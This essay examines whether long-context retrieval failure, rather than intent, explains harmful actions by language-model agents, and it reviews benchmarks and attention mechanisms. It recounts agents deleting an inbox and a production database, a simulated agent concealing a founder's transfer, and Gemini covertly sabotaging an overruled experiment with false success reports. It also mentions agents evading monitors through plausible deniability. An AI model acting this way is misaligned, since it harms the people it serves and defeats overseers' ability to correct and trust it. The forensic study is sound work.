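# Did the agent miss the fact? Long-context retrieval failure as an explanation for language-model agent misbehavior

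## Why a missed fact can look like bad intent

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks such as reading files, sending messages, running commands and paying bills. An agent's input can run to hundreds of pages, and models do not reliably pick out one fact from that much text. This lapse is called long-context retrieval failure, where "retrieval" means picking out a fact from the model's own input, not searching an outside database. An agent that misses a user's rule in this way may break it. Someone who then finds the rule in the transcript may naturally conclude that the model read it and went against it, but the action shows a weakness in reading and is weak evidence about the model's intentions.

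### How an agent's input grows

Before a model reads a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, counting both input and output. Windows are now very large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for that model, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a window of one million tokens for a model released in September 2026. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so that window holds about 2,500 pages.

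An agent fills this space as it works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. Earlier material therefore stays in place, and new material is added after it.

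The prompt opens with a system prompt, which holds standing instructions on how to behave and use tools. The system prompt takes up about 4,200 tokens in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated session with the coding agent Claude Code. Further instructions and the user's request follow. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight it should have. The input then grows as tool results, the model's own reasoning and more user messages are added (He, 2026, *Context Engineering for AI Agents*). If the agent reads a mailbox, the mail comes in as tool results, so a warning from the firm's lawyers enters in the same form as a newsletter.

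When the token count passes a set threshold, the program replaces the history with a shorter summary, a step engineers call compaction. Facts lost in compaction are a separate problem from facts the model overlooks. Problems can also start well before the context window is full. Anthropic's *Context windows* reports that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

### A payment and four links

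Suppose a firm lets an agent handle its payments. The agent has 120,000 tokens of mail in its input, which is about 300 pages and roughly an eighth of what GPT-6 Astra accepts. One message says not to pay a certain vendor until the lawyers approve. It is 48,000 tokens in, around page 120, so its depth (its position as a percentage of the input's length) is 40%. When the agent first read the message, it was the newest thing in the input, at a depth of nearly 100%, but later mail pushed it back. When an invoice from the vendor comes up, the agent pays it.

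The lawyers' message is the key fact, meaning the information on which the judgment of the action depends. Without it, the payment is routine. A reviewer who has heard about the dispute can search for the vendor's name and find the message in seconds. This makes the agent look worse than it may deserve, because the reviewer knows what to look for, while the agent was processing an invoice that didn't mention lawyers.

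For the payment to show intent, a chain of four links has to hold.

1. The message was in the input at the moment of payment. If the agent never opened that thread, or compaction had dropped it, the fact was absent and the model had nothing to obey.
2. The model retrieved the message. If the message was there and the model did not pick it out when it mattered, this is a retrieval failure.
3. The model understood that the message bore on this payment. Perhaps the lawyers named the parent company and the invoice carries a trade name, or the model took a later approval of some other contract for the approval it was waiting for. A model that can repeat the key fact but does not apply it when it reasons or acts shows a use failure.
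4. The model overrode the message. It had the hold in view, took it to cover this invoice, and paid anyway.

Only the override is defiance. The bank transfer is the same in every case.

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a very similar agent, which handles a company's budget requests, and lists more ways it can go wrong. An agent that approves an invalid request may have lost track of a budget limit it read earlier. It may also have chosen the wrong tool, broken a policy instruction, assumed something false or started from an unworkable plan. The paper uses "long-context failure" only for cases where the model fails to retrieve and use information from a long run, and classifies failures of instruction-following, knowledge and planning separately. So even if an agent that paid the wrong vendor wasn't being defiant, it may have made one of these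 other innocent mistakes rather than missed the message.

Accounts of real incidents tend to run these possibilities together. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw delete her inbox. Fortune (2026) reported that it did so ignoring instructions to ask for confirmation first, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written summary in a public incident monitor, likewise has the agent ignoring a critical safety rule. Yue's own explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, is that her large inbox triggered compaction and the instruction got lost in it. On that account the agent had no rule left to ignore when it began deleting. (It also kept going after she typed several orders to stop. Those orders need their own explanation, starting with whether they had reached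 the model's input yet.)

Two months later, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 destroyed the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, reports that when the founder asked why, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands and said, "I violated every principle I was given." By contrast, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), another AI-written summary, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task.

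The confession is weaker evidence than it sounds. Asking a model why it did something terrible directs it to its rules, and a model that can find a rule when asked may still have missed it when it acted. The quoted rule also doesn't closely match what the agent did. It concerns commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, but Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that the agent wiped the data with a single call to the company's cloud provider. A model could have noticed the rule and failed to connect it with that call.

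The chain also has to be checked separately for each action. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was winding up his startup. He told it to notify investors of a final distribution of $180,000, and it notified all eleven. His files included a lawyer's note telling him not to send any such notice until she had approved the figure, and a spreadsheet line recording a $35,000 transfer to the founder. In the paper's order of events, the agent opened the folder with the lawyers' correspondence only after it had sent the notices. If so, the note may not have been in its input when it sent them, in which case the first link fails for that action.

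The agent's next actions are harder to excuse. After reading the files, it wrote to a doubtful investor without mentioning the transfer, then removed the line from the spreadsheet at the founder's request. Even here, the model never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. In a neighboring run, GPT-5.5 spotted the problem and refused to send the notice, which proves that it can recognize the hazard but not that it did so in the run where it complied.

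In another of their simulations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was working as a research agent on a fictional project. It had objected to an experiment, and the project lead had told it that the decision was final. In its reasoning, Gemini noted that cancelling the job would alert the team, then wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It planted a file of zeros that made the experiment do nothing and reported success. Gemini sabotaged the work covertly in 11 of 20 runs. A model that had overlooked the decision would have had no reason to plan around it. Lynch and colleagues treat written reasoning with caution, since it may not reflect what drove the behavior, but this transcript cannot be read as an oversight.

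### Mistake or misalignment

Finding out why a model took a bad action has come to be called model forensics. Its central distinction, between misalignment and mistakes, comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts the risks of advanced AI by what drives them. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, while a system that makes a mistake does not know that its outputs will lead to harm the developer did not intend. The paper's example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and causes an outage by overloading a line it did not know needed maintenance.

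*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by model-forensics researchers on the Alignment Forum, adopts these terms and defines them relative to the user's intent. A bad action is misalignment if the system "knew it violated user intent, but proceeded anyways", and a mistake if the system caused harm without realizing it. In the payment example, an absent fact, a retrieval failure or a use failure makes the payment a mistake if the model did not realize it was going against the firm's wishes, while an override makes it misalignment.

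The answer then depends on what "knew" means, and the two sources differ on this. Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly. They count a factor as known if the system could in principle predict it, even when the model cannot put it into words and only a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity) could detect it. As a contrasting case, they describe a system that tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral, when nobody had told the system where the user was. The lawyers' message doesn't fit clearly into either category. The firm did supply it, and some trace of it might be detectable inside the model even if it played no part in the decision to pay. The forensics post's plainer question, whether the model realized what it was doing, is easier to apply to a case like this.

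Any claim about what the agent knew must also specify when it knew it. According to the post, a model may hold a belief at one point in the text and not at another. An agent might note the legal hold correctly when the message arrives, then pay the vendor 70,000 tokens later without the hold playing any part in its reasoning. The early note shows only that the model once registered the hold. Whether the payment was a mistake or misalignment depends on what the model believed when it paid.

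The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the agent missed the message, the firm can repeat the hold next to each invoice or limit the mail to threads that concern the vendor. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend hiding irrelevant observations from the model to address long-context failures. Shah and colleagues add that more capable models should make fewer mistakes, and that a "shield", a separate check on each action before it takes effect, can catch many of the rest. A payment system that refuses to pay any vendor on a hold list would be one such shield.

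None of these measures addresses the cause if the model knew the fact. A reminder would repeat what it already knew, and a shorter input would only make it easier to find a message it had already found. The check on payments might stop this transfer, but the forensics post warns that such safeguards can fail against a model that means to cause harm. Its example is an agent that deletes the code monitoring it. A simple filter on destructive commands should be enough if the model is confused, but a model intent on subversion will get around the filter. Stopping that model requires stronger, more expensive measures, and a developer will want good evidence before adopting them.

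Blaming a missed fact can therefore clear a wrongly accused model or wrongly excuse a guilty one. Innocent causes are worth looking for, since the post collects ten alarming behaviors for which investigators found benign explanations. These cases support this particular explanation less than their number suggests, because the post attributes none of them to a fact lost in a long input. In most, the model misread its situation, for example by mistaking a test for an attack on it. The closest case involves Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, which was asked to write a prompt that would make a weaker model better at math. It often copied material from the validation set straight into the prompt. It stopped when the researchers made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, and they concluded that it had shown poor judgment rather than cheated deliberately.

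The same explanation can also excuse a model that knew the fact, because a long document can be blamed whether or not the model missed anything. The post predicts that a competent misaligned model will act where it has plausible deniability, and it has plenty when the only message forbidding a payment is 180 pages back.

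## What long-context tests show about which facts are missed

A model's chance of missing a message 180 pages back depends on the model, the length of the input, the message's position and the kind of fact it contains. Since 2023 researchers have measured these effects, mostly by putting a fact into a long text and asking the model about it. The best models of 2026 nearly always pass such tests, even on inputs close to a million tokens. Scores are much lower on a demanding task that requires facts from many places in the input. Researchers also tell the model what to look for in these tests, which is help that an agent with a mailbox doesn't get.

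### Needles and their depth

Greg Kamradt published the best-known test, needle-in-a-haystack, in 2023. The tester inserts one sentence, the needle, into a long series of unrelated essays, the haystack, and asks the model a question that the sentence answers. The tester repeats this with different haystack lengths and needle depths, and records the results in a grid of length against depth. In principle, an investigator could look up the payment example in the cell for 120,000 tokens and 40% depth.

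*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared 59 models on a wide range of long-context tasks and found that most scored either perfectly or close to zero on the original needle test. The test can therefore identify a model whose long context window doesn't work at all, but it can't predict how well a working model will do on harder tasks.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave the needle more competition. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage that answered it. They mixed the answering passage with 9, 19 or 29 others, which a search program had picked as the most relevant passages without the answer. Then they moved the answering passage from the front of the input to the back, so that only its depth changed. With 20 passages, these were the shares of correct answers:

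| Place of the answering passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% | 68.6% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 57.4% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 55.3% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.5% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the U-shaped curve the paper is known for. It did best when the answer was at the beginning, fairly well when it was at the end, and worst when it was in the middle. With twenty passages and the answer in the tenth, it scored slightly below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages. Claude-1.3 had a much flatter curve, and LongChat-13B, an open model, did little better with the answer at the end than in the middle. Even in 2023, then, an investigator could not assume that the answer's position affected every model in the same way.

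These scores don't apply directly to an agent. The longest input in this experiment, thirty passages, was only about 4,400 tokens, and the payment agent's input is about 27 times as long. The scores also overstate how well the models read, since a model can answer a trivia question from its training without finding the passage, but its training won't tell it which vendor the lawyers have put on hold.

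Liu and colleagues tested whether models could look up an item without relying on memorized facts or meaning. They gave each model a list of paired random codes in JSON, a common format for structured data, and asked for the partner of one code. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect even with 300 pairs, about 15,000 tokens. The long-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6% when the requested pair was at the worst position in the list, but it scored 100% when the researchers put the requested code before the list as well as after it.

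That jump is a reason to worry about agents, which often read a message before they know it matters, such as an email about an invoice they haven't received yet. But showing the model the question before the text barely changed the results on the Wikipedia questions, so this may matter less in ordinary language than in a list of random codes.

Studies of longer inputs found different effects of a fact's position. Yen and colleagues placed facts at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The models generally did best with facts near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, tested eleven positions in its own version of the needle test and found no notable difference among them. Position did matter in another of its tasks,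 where models had to copy a long run of one repeated word that contained a single different word. They put the different word in the right place most often when it came early.

So the fact that a message was in the middle explains little. GPT-3.5-Turbo did badly with facts at a depth of 40%, the models in HELMET often did better there than at the start, and the models of 2025 showed no clear difference on an easy question. The poor results at the start of long inputs are weak evidence that models overlook system prompts, which are also placed there. Yen and colleagues put random codes and encyclopedia passages at the start, and these have none of the priority that a system prompt has.

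### Effective context length

The size of a model's context window is also a poor predictor of what the model will miss. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo and the version with a window four times as large scored almost identically on inputs short enough for both. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) aims to measure how much of its advertised window a model can use.

Hsieh and colleagues' benchmark has 13 tasks in four categories. The retrieval tasks extend the needle test with look-alike needles, or with several needles to find at once. In the tracing task, statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 are scattered through the input, and the model has to list every variable that equals 12345. In the aggregation tasks, the model has to find the most frequent words in a long list. The question-answering tasks place the paragraph containing the answer among others from the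 same collection. They ran 17 models at six input lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples of each task at each length.

A model's effective context length is the longest tested input at which its average score beats a chosen pass mark of 85.6%. That mark is the average score of Llama 2 7B, a small and older open model, at 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 had a context window of 128,000 tokens, but its effective context length was 64,000. It scored 87.0% at that length and 81.2% at 128,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.4% at 128,000 tokens and passed at every tested length. All 17 models advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half of them passed at that length.

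An agent working beyond this figure did not necessarily miss whatever it failed to act on. If GPT-4 ran the payment agent at 120,000 tokens, the length alone wouldn't be enough to conclude that it missed the hold. The average includes tasks such as counting words, which have little to do with noticing a rule, and almost all of the models stayed close to perfect on the plain needle test.

Effective context length also mixes general ability with the effect of input length. LWM, an open model with an advertised window of a million tokens, lost about 17 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, while Llama 3.1 70B lost about 30. Yet LWM's effective context length is below 4,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 70B's is 64,000, because LWM started under the pass mark. The drop in score from short to long inputs is more useful to an investigator who wants to know how a long input affected an agent. RULER also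 gives only one average per length, so it can't show whether a fact's depth in the input mattered.

Model size matters too. Hsieh and colleagues compared three sizes of Yi, an open model family, with the same training data and context window. The largest did better than the smallest at 4,000 tokens, and its performance fell less as the input grew. A developer who saves money by giving part of an agent's work to a smaller model should therefore expect more misses in that part.

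Wrong answers on these tests don't always mean the model missed a fact. On a word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, over 80% of the largest Yi model's output was a string copied from the worked example at the top of the prompt. In HELMET, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored low mainly because it did not follow the required format. It often left out the citation markers, and it sometimes refused to answer because of copyright concerns. Anyone who cites a low benchmark score to argue that an agent probably missed a rule should first examine the model's wrong answers.

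### What makes a fact hard to find

A plain needle is easy to find partly because it repeats the words of the question, so a model can succeed by matching words. In RULER's basic version, the text contains a sentence giving "the special magic number" for some topic, and the question asks for the special magic number for that topic.

NoLiMa, a test that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, removes this help. In an example Chroma quotes, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Connecting the two requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma reports that performance drops significantly on such pairs, and that 72.4% of them require outside knowledge, so a model may fail because it lacks that knowledge. A wrong answer also doesn't distinguish a retrieval failure from a use failure, because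 a model that found the sentence about Yuki but drew no conclusion from it would get the same score as one that overlooked it.

Chroma's own experiment was cleaner. It used eight needles for each question, some worded much like the question and others less so. Chroma measured similarity as the cosine between the embeddings of the question and the needle. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and a cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction. For one set of needles, the values ranged from 0.445 to 0.775. In short inputs, the stronger models found even the least similar needles, so the pairs were not too hard in themselves. As Chroma added irrelevant text, accuracy fell faster for the less similar needles. The question and needle stayed the same, which leaves input length as the cause.

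The lawyers' message in the payment example could fall anywhere on this scale. If it names the vendor and says "do not pay", it shares words with the invoice. If it names the parent company and asks colleagues to "keep everything as it is for now", it shares almost none, and the agent should be more likely to miss it in a long mailbox.

Facts that resemble the answer make it even harder to find. In one test, Chroma asked models for the best writing advice the writer got from a college classmate. Chroma placed up to four near misses around the true answer, such as advice from a professor, or advice from the classmate that the writer had since stopped believing in. A single near miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger for longer inputs. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often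 gave a wrong one confidently.

A real mailbox contains many messages that resemble the one the agent needs. These may include a hold on another vendor, a hold that the lawyers lifted last year, and an approval of a different contract with the same company. If the agent loses track of the relevant message, a model that tends to answer confidently may mistake the wrong approval for the right one and pay, while a model that tends to abstain may stop and ask. Only the mistaken payment produces an incident for someone to investigate.

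In an extreme version of this test, Hsieh and colleagues filled the haystack with needles of the same form. At 256,000 tokens, the largest Yi model scored about 40 points lower than in the easier settings. It often returned a value that was near the correct one in the text.

The effects of the surrounding text are harder to predict. All 18 models Chroma tested did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences than when the essays kept their logical order, and Chroma doesn't explain why. Chroma also found that off-topic needles were easier to find than on-topic ones in a haystack of essays, but that the needle's topic made almost no difference in a haystack of scientific papers. It is therefore risky to use a test with one kind of filler to estimate an agent's chance of missing a fact in another kind of text.

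An agent often needs more than one fact. When Hsieh and colleagues asked the Yi model for eight needles instead of one, its score dropped by about 15 points. When several values belonged to the same key, it often repeated some and left others out. Even a small failure rate adds up over many facts. If a model finds any given rule with probability p, and its misses are independent, it finds all n rules with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.98 and n = 8, that is about 85%, so roughly one run in seven would miss at least one rule. Misses are probably not independent, since some rules are harder to spot than others, but the chance of missing at least one still rises with the number of rules.

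The lawyers said not to pay until they approve, so a payment agent that finds the hold also has to check that no approval followed. Chroma mentions AbsenceBench, a test of whether models can recognize that a given piece of text is missing, and reports that performance on it also degrades as inputs grow.

As inputs get longer, scores fall most on tasks that require a model to weigh or combine many parts of the input. In HELMET, Llama 3.1 70B found the needle in the plain needle-in-a-haystack test every time, at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Over the same range, its score for ranking passages by relevance fell from 83.5 to 24.5, and its score for answering questions with correct citations fell from 44.3 to 7.5. GPT-4o's citation score barely changed, but its ranking score fell from 86.9 to 50.0.

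Yen and colleagues also measured how well the artificial tests predict the realistic ones, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order. None of the artificial tests averaged above 0.8. Tests with look-alike needles predicted the realistic tests better than the plain needle test did, and questions over retrieved documents predicted them better still.

The closest match to the payment example is another part of the Chroma study, which used 306 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark. The histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, nearly the size of the payment agent's mailbox. Chroma also cut each history down to the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better on the short versions. Letting the models reason before answering helped on both versions but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet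 4 was asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. It replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did.

The models were generally best at questions about information that had changed during the chats, which is encouraging for cases where a later message lifts a hold. They were worst at questions that drew on several separate conversations when reasoning was switched on. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly, but it has published its code, and comparing the same question at two lengths is a sound design.

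### Scores in 2026

The studies above used models from 2023 to 2025, and progress since then has been fast. Developers now report scores on multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), which is much harder than a plain needle test. The model reads a long conversation in which the user makes several very similar requests, and it has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. For example, the user might ask for eight poems on the same subject at different points, and then ask for the third one again. The model has to keep track of the poems' order and distinguish the third from seven very similar ones.

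*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post from March, collected results for the version with eight needles. Near a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%, although all three accepted inputs of that size. Later that year, OpenAI published scores for two newer models, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reported scores for the model of that name and its predecessor. In the table, 256K means 256,000 tokens and 1M means a million.

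| Model | Score at 256K–512K | Score at 512K–1M | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 66.3% | 55.5% | Meta |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5% | 98.1% | Meta |

Meta calls the test simply MRCR but lists the same two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI does, so the rows are probably comparable. Willison suggested on his blog that OpenAI may have "vanquished" a long-standing challenge.

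An investigator should look up scores for the exact model involved. At 700,000 tokens on a task like this one, GPT-5.4 would probably miss the fact, while GPT-6 Astra rarely would. Versions with nearly the same name can differ just as much, as the two Muse Spark models do. But OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini, Meta's has none for Claude Opus 5 or Gemini, and the scores from March are too old to use for current models.

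Scores can also depend on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort setting. Meta compares Muse Spark 1.3 at "max" with version 1.2 at "xhigh", so some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. A company that runs its agent at a lower setting to save money can't assume the published score applies.

Combining facts still seems hard. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* reports results on a benchmark of long, fragmented medical records, from which the model has to piece together what a professional reviewing an insurance or healthcare case would need. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate is 41.7%, although it scores 96.3% on MRCR with inputs of up to a million tokens.

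Astra may find the right entries in a medical file and misjudge them, or leave out one item that the graders require, so that contrast doesn't show that it overlooks half of what is in the file. A version of the test with only the relevant pages, like Chroma's shortened chats, would show how much of the difficulty comes from length. Without it, the result supports only the weaker claim that a model that can find a specified passage may still fail to work out what a long file implies.

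The best models no longer have some of the older weaknesses. They find plain needles, and they can pick one item out of eight look-alikes in an input of more than 2,000 pages. It's less clear how much they still struggle with facts that share few words with the question. Chroma measured this weakness in July 2025, on models that have since had several successors. It has probably shrunk, given how quickly MRCR scores have risen, but MRCR can't confirm this because its final request describes the target closely.

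### When nobody asks for the fact

Each of these tests gives the model a task that directs it to the material it needs. In the needle test, the question is about the needle, and in MRCR, the prompt specifies which earlier answer to repeat. The payment agent gets an invoice, and nothing in the invoice prompts it to consider whether the mail contains a reason not to pay. Unless the agent considers this, the lawyers' message can't help.

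An agent's retrieval can therefore fail in two ways. The model may search its input for a reason not to pay and fail to find the message, or it may never search. A model that scores high on MRCR is unlikely to fail when it searches. But its score gives little information about how often it doesn't search at all, so an agent built on a high-scoring model could still miss a rule that way.

According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, earlier models sometimes treated a message that a user sent mid-task as a new goal, and lost track of the original request or earlier constraints. OpenAI says Astra handles this better but gives no figure. The trigger in these cases was a new message, so a model may lose track of a constraint even when the input is not especially long.

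Unlike the models in these tests, agents can take notes as they work. When the hold arrived, the payment agent had the chance to write down that this vendor must wait. If it did, the note is a second copy of the fact, perhaps much closer to the invoice and in plainer words. A test that gives the model 120,000 tokens at once, with the question at the end, leaves no chance to take notes along the way, so it may overstate the risk that an agent will miss a fact.

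These results suggest roughly what to expect in the payment example. Suppose the agent runs on GPT-6 Astra. Its input of 120,000 tokens is less than half as long as the shortest inputs in OpenAI's table, where Astra scored 100%. If someone asked it which vendors the lawyers had put on hold, it would almost certainly find a message that names this vendor. Success is less certain if the message names only the parent company, if the mailbox also contains a dozen holds that no longer apply, or if the lawyers spread their condition over three threads. With an open model from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 70B, a miss would be unsurprising in any of those harder cases.

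## Why a fact in the input goes unfound or unused

Benchmark scores show how often a model misses facts, but not why. A model may fail to find a fact, or find it and fail to apply it. Researchers can explain the first failure fairly well, at least in small open models. They have measured the second but understand it less.

### Attention dilution

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Tokens exchange information through an operation called attention, which each layer runs many times in parallel, in units called heads. For the token it is processing, a head computes a query, a list of numbers that represents what to look for. Each token so far also has a key, which the head compares with the query, and a value, which holds the information the token can pass on. The head gives token t a score

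s_t = (q · k_t) / √d

where q is the query, k_t is the token's key and d is the length of these lists. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The head outputs the average of all the values, weighted by α. A token's weight therefore depends on its own score and on how many other tokens are in the sum.

If one token in the lawyers' message scores 8 points higher than every other token in the mailbox, its weight in an input of n tokens is 2,981 / (2,981 + n − 1), since e⁸ is about 2,981.

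| Tokens in the input | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 23% |
| 120,000 | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

The token is equally relevant in the first and last rows, but in the last row attention is split among more tokens. Researchers call this attention dilution. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that dilution must eventually happen whenever the scores are bounded above and below. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the lead a token needs to keep its weight grows only with the logarithm of n. In this example, a lead of 12.8 points instead of 8 would preserve the 75% at 120,000 tokens, and training might well teach a model to produce such a lead.

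Tokens that wrongly look relevant draw much more attention away from the right token than ordinary text does. If twelve tokens from other legal holds score as high as the right one, its attention weight in a 1,000-token input drops to 7.5%. It would take about 37,000 tokens of ordinary text to lower the weight that far. This is consistent with Chroma's finding that a few similar but wrong passages lower accuracy.

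A small attention weight on a fact doesn't always change the answer. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) notes that a later step in the network rescales the output, which can restore a weak signal if there are few competing signals. So the formula alone isn't enough to show that dilution causes the model to miss facts.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to name the one document out of 256 that answers a query. They then tested it with 500 to 10,000 documents in the input. At 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, its accuracy on web-search queries fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total output shrank by only about a third, because material from the wrong documents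 replaced material from the right one.

Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy at the largest size to about 17%, which is good evidence that dilution caused much of the collapse. The task was also very hard, with many wrong documents that closely resembled right ones, and a conventional search program built on the same small model reached only 20.2%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test, but outsiders can't inspect its attention, so dilution is only a plausible guess for its decline.

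A model can also concentrate its attention on the wrong part of the input. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained even smaller models on inputs of about 8,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Sharpening the attention of a standard model largely restored its ability to find needles at 32,000 tokens. Another design, which picks a fixed number of text blocks to attend to, kept its attention nearly as concentrated as before, but its accuracy on single needles still fell from 89% to 25% because it picked the wrong blocks.

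Dilution is therefore proven to make small models miss facts when the input is far longer than those they were trained on. We don't know how much it matters for a frontier model reading 120,000 tokens of mail, which fit well within its context window.

### Position and training

Dilution would affect a fact equally wherever it appears in the input. But according to *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024), a transformer's position encoding and causal mask treat positions differently.

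Attention by itself ignores word order, so designers add a position encoding. The most common type, rotary encoding, rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, which makes the attention score depend on the distance between two tokens. In an input longer than any in training, some of these angles are new to the model. One of the models that Hu and colleagues trained with rotary encoding found every needle at 8,000 tokens and none at 16,000. After they rescaled the angles and sharpened the attention slightly, without retraining, the model found every needle at 16,000 tokens and 71% at 128,000. This is strong evidence about inputs longer than those in training, but we can learn little from it about an agent that stays within the lengths its developer trained for.

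The causal mask lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. The first tokens can influence everything after them, directly and through the tokens in between, and this advantage grows with each layer. Xinyi Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a simplified network the mask pulls attention toward the start, while position encodings pull it toward recent text. They also trained tiny networks on sequences of eight items. A U-shaped curve like the one in *Lost in the Middle* appeared only when the training data favored both ends.

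Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues instead that the U-shape exists before any training. In his account, the mask favors the start and residual connections favor the end. Residual connections carry each token's information past the attention step unchanged, and the earlier theory's equations omit them. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include both residual connections and position encodings, and also derive curves that are often U-shaped.

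All three theories describe how much influence each position has, not how often a trained model misses a fact there. Training can apparently overcome the bias, since 2025 models found needles about equally well at every depth. The causal mask therefore doesn't by itself explain why a current model missed a message in the middle of its mail.

Training data may matter more, because it gives models relatively few pairs of distant tokens to learn from. A text of 10,000 tokens contains 9,990 pairs of tokens that are 10 apart but only 10 pairs that are 9,990 apart, and most texts are much shorter. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) compared models with different maximum training lengths and found that they reached similar effective context lengths once they had been trained on the distances involved about equally often. Reaching an effective length of 1,280 tokens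 took about 100 billion examples. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that most open models have an effective length well under half of their nominal training length.

This evidence is correlational and comes from models with far shorter inputs than today's, but it suggests a simple remedy: more training at long distances. Such training may be one reason scores have risen so much by 2026.

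### Retrieval heads

A small share of attention heads retrieves much of the information a model uses from far back in its input. Wenhao Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found these heads with needle tests. They counted a head as copying a needle token if it gave that token its highest attention weight as the model wrote the same token. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle it copies. In every model they examined, from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and they called these retrieval heads.

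Switching off the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's needle-in-a-haystack score to below 50%. Switching off the same number of random heads did much less harm. Retrieval heads are the best-supported part of the explanation because the experiment changed the suspected cause and retrieval then failed.

The heads also behaved differently depending on the kind of error. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which carries little information. When it gave an answer from the wrong part of the text, the heads were active but attended to the wrong sentence. In the payment example, the first pattern would correspond to an agent that found no hold, and the second to one that found a hold on some other vendor.

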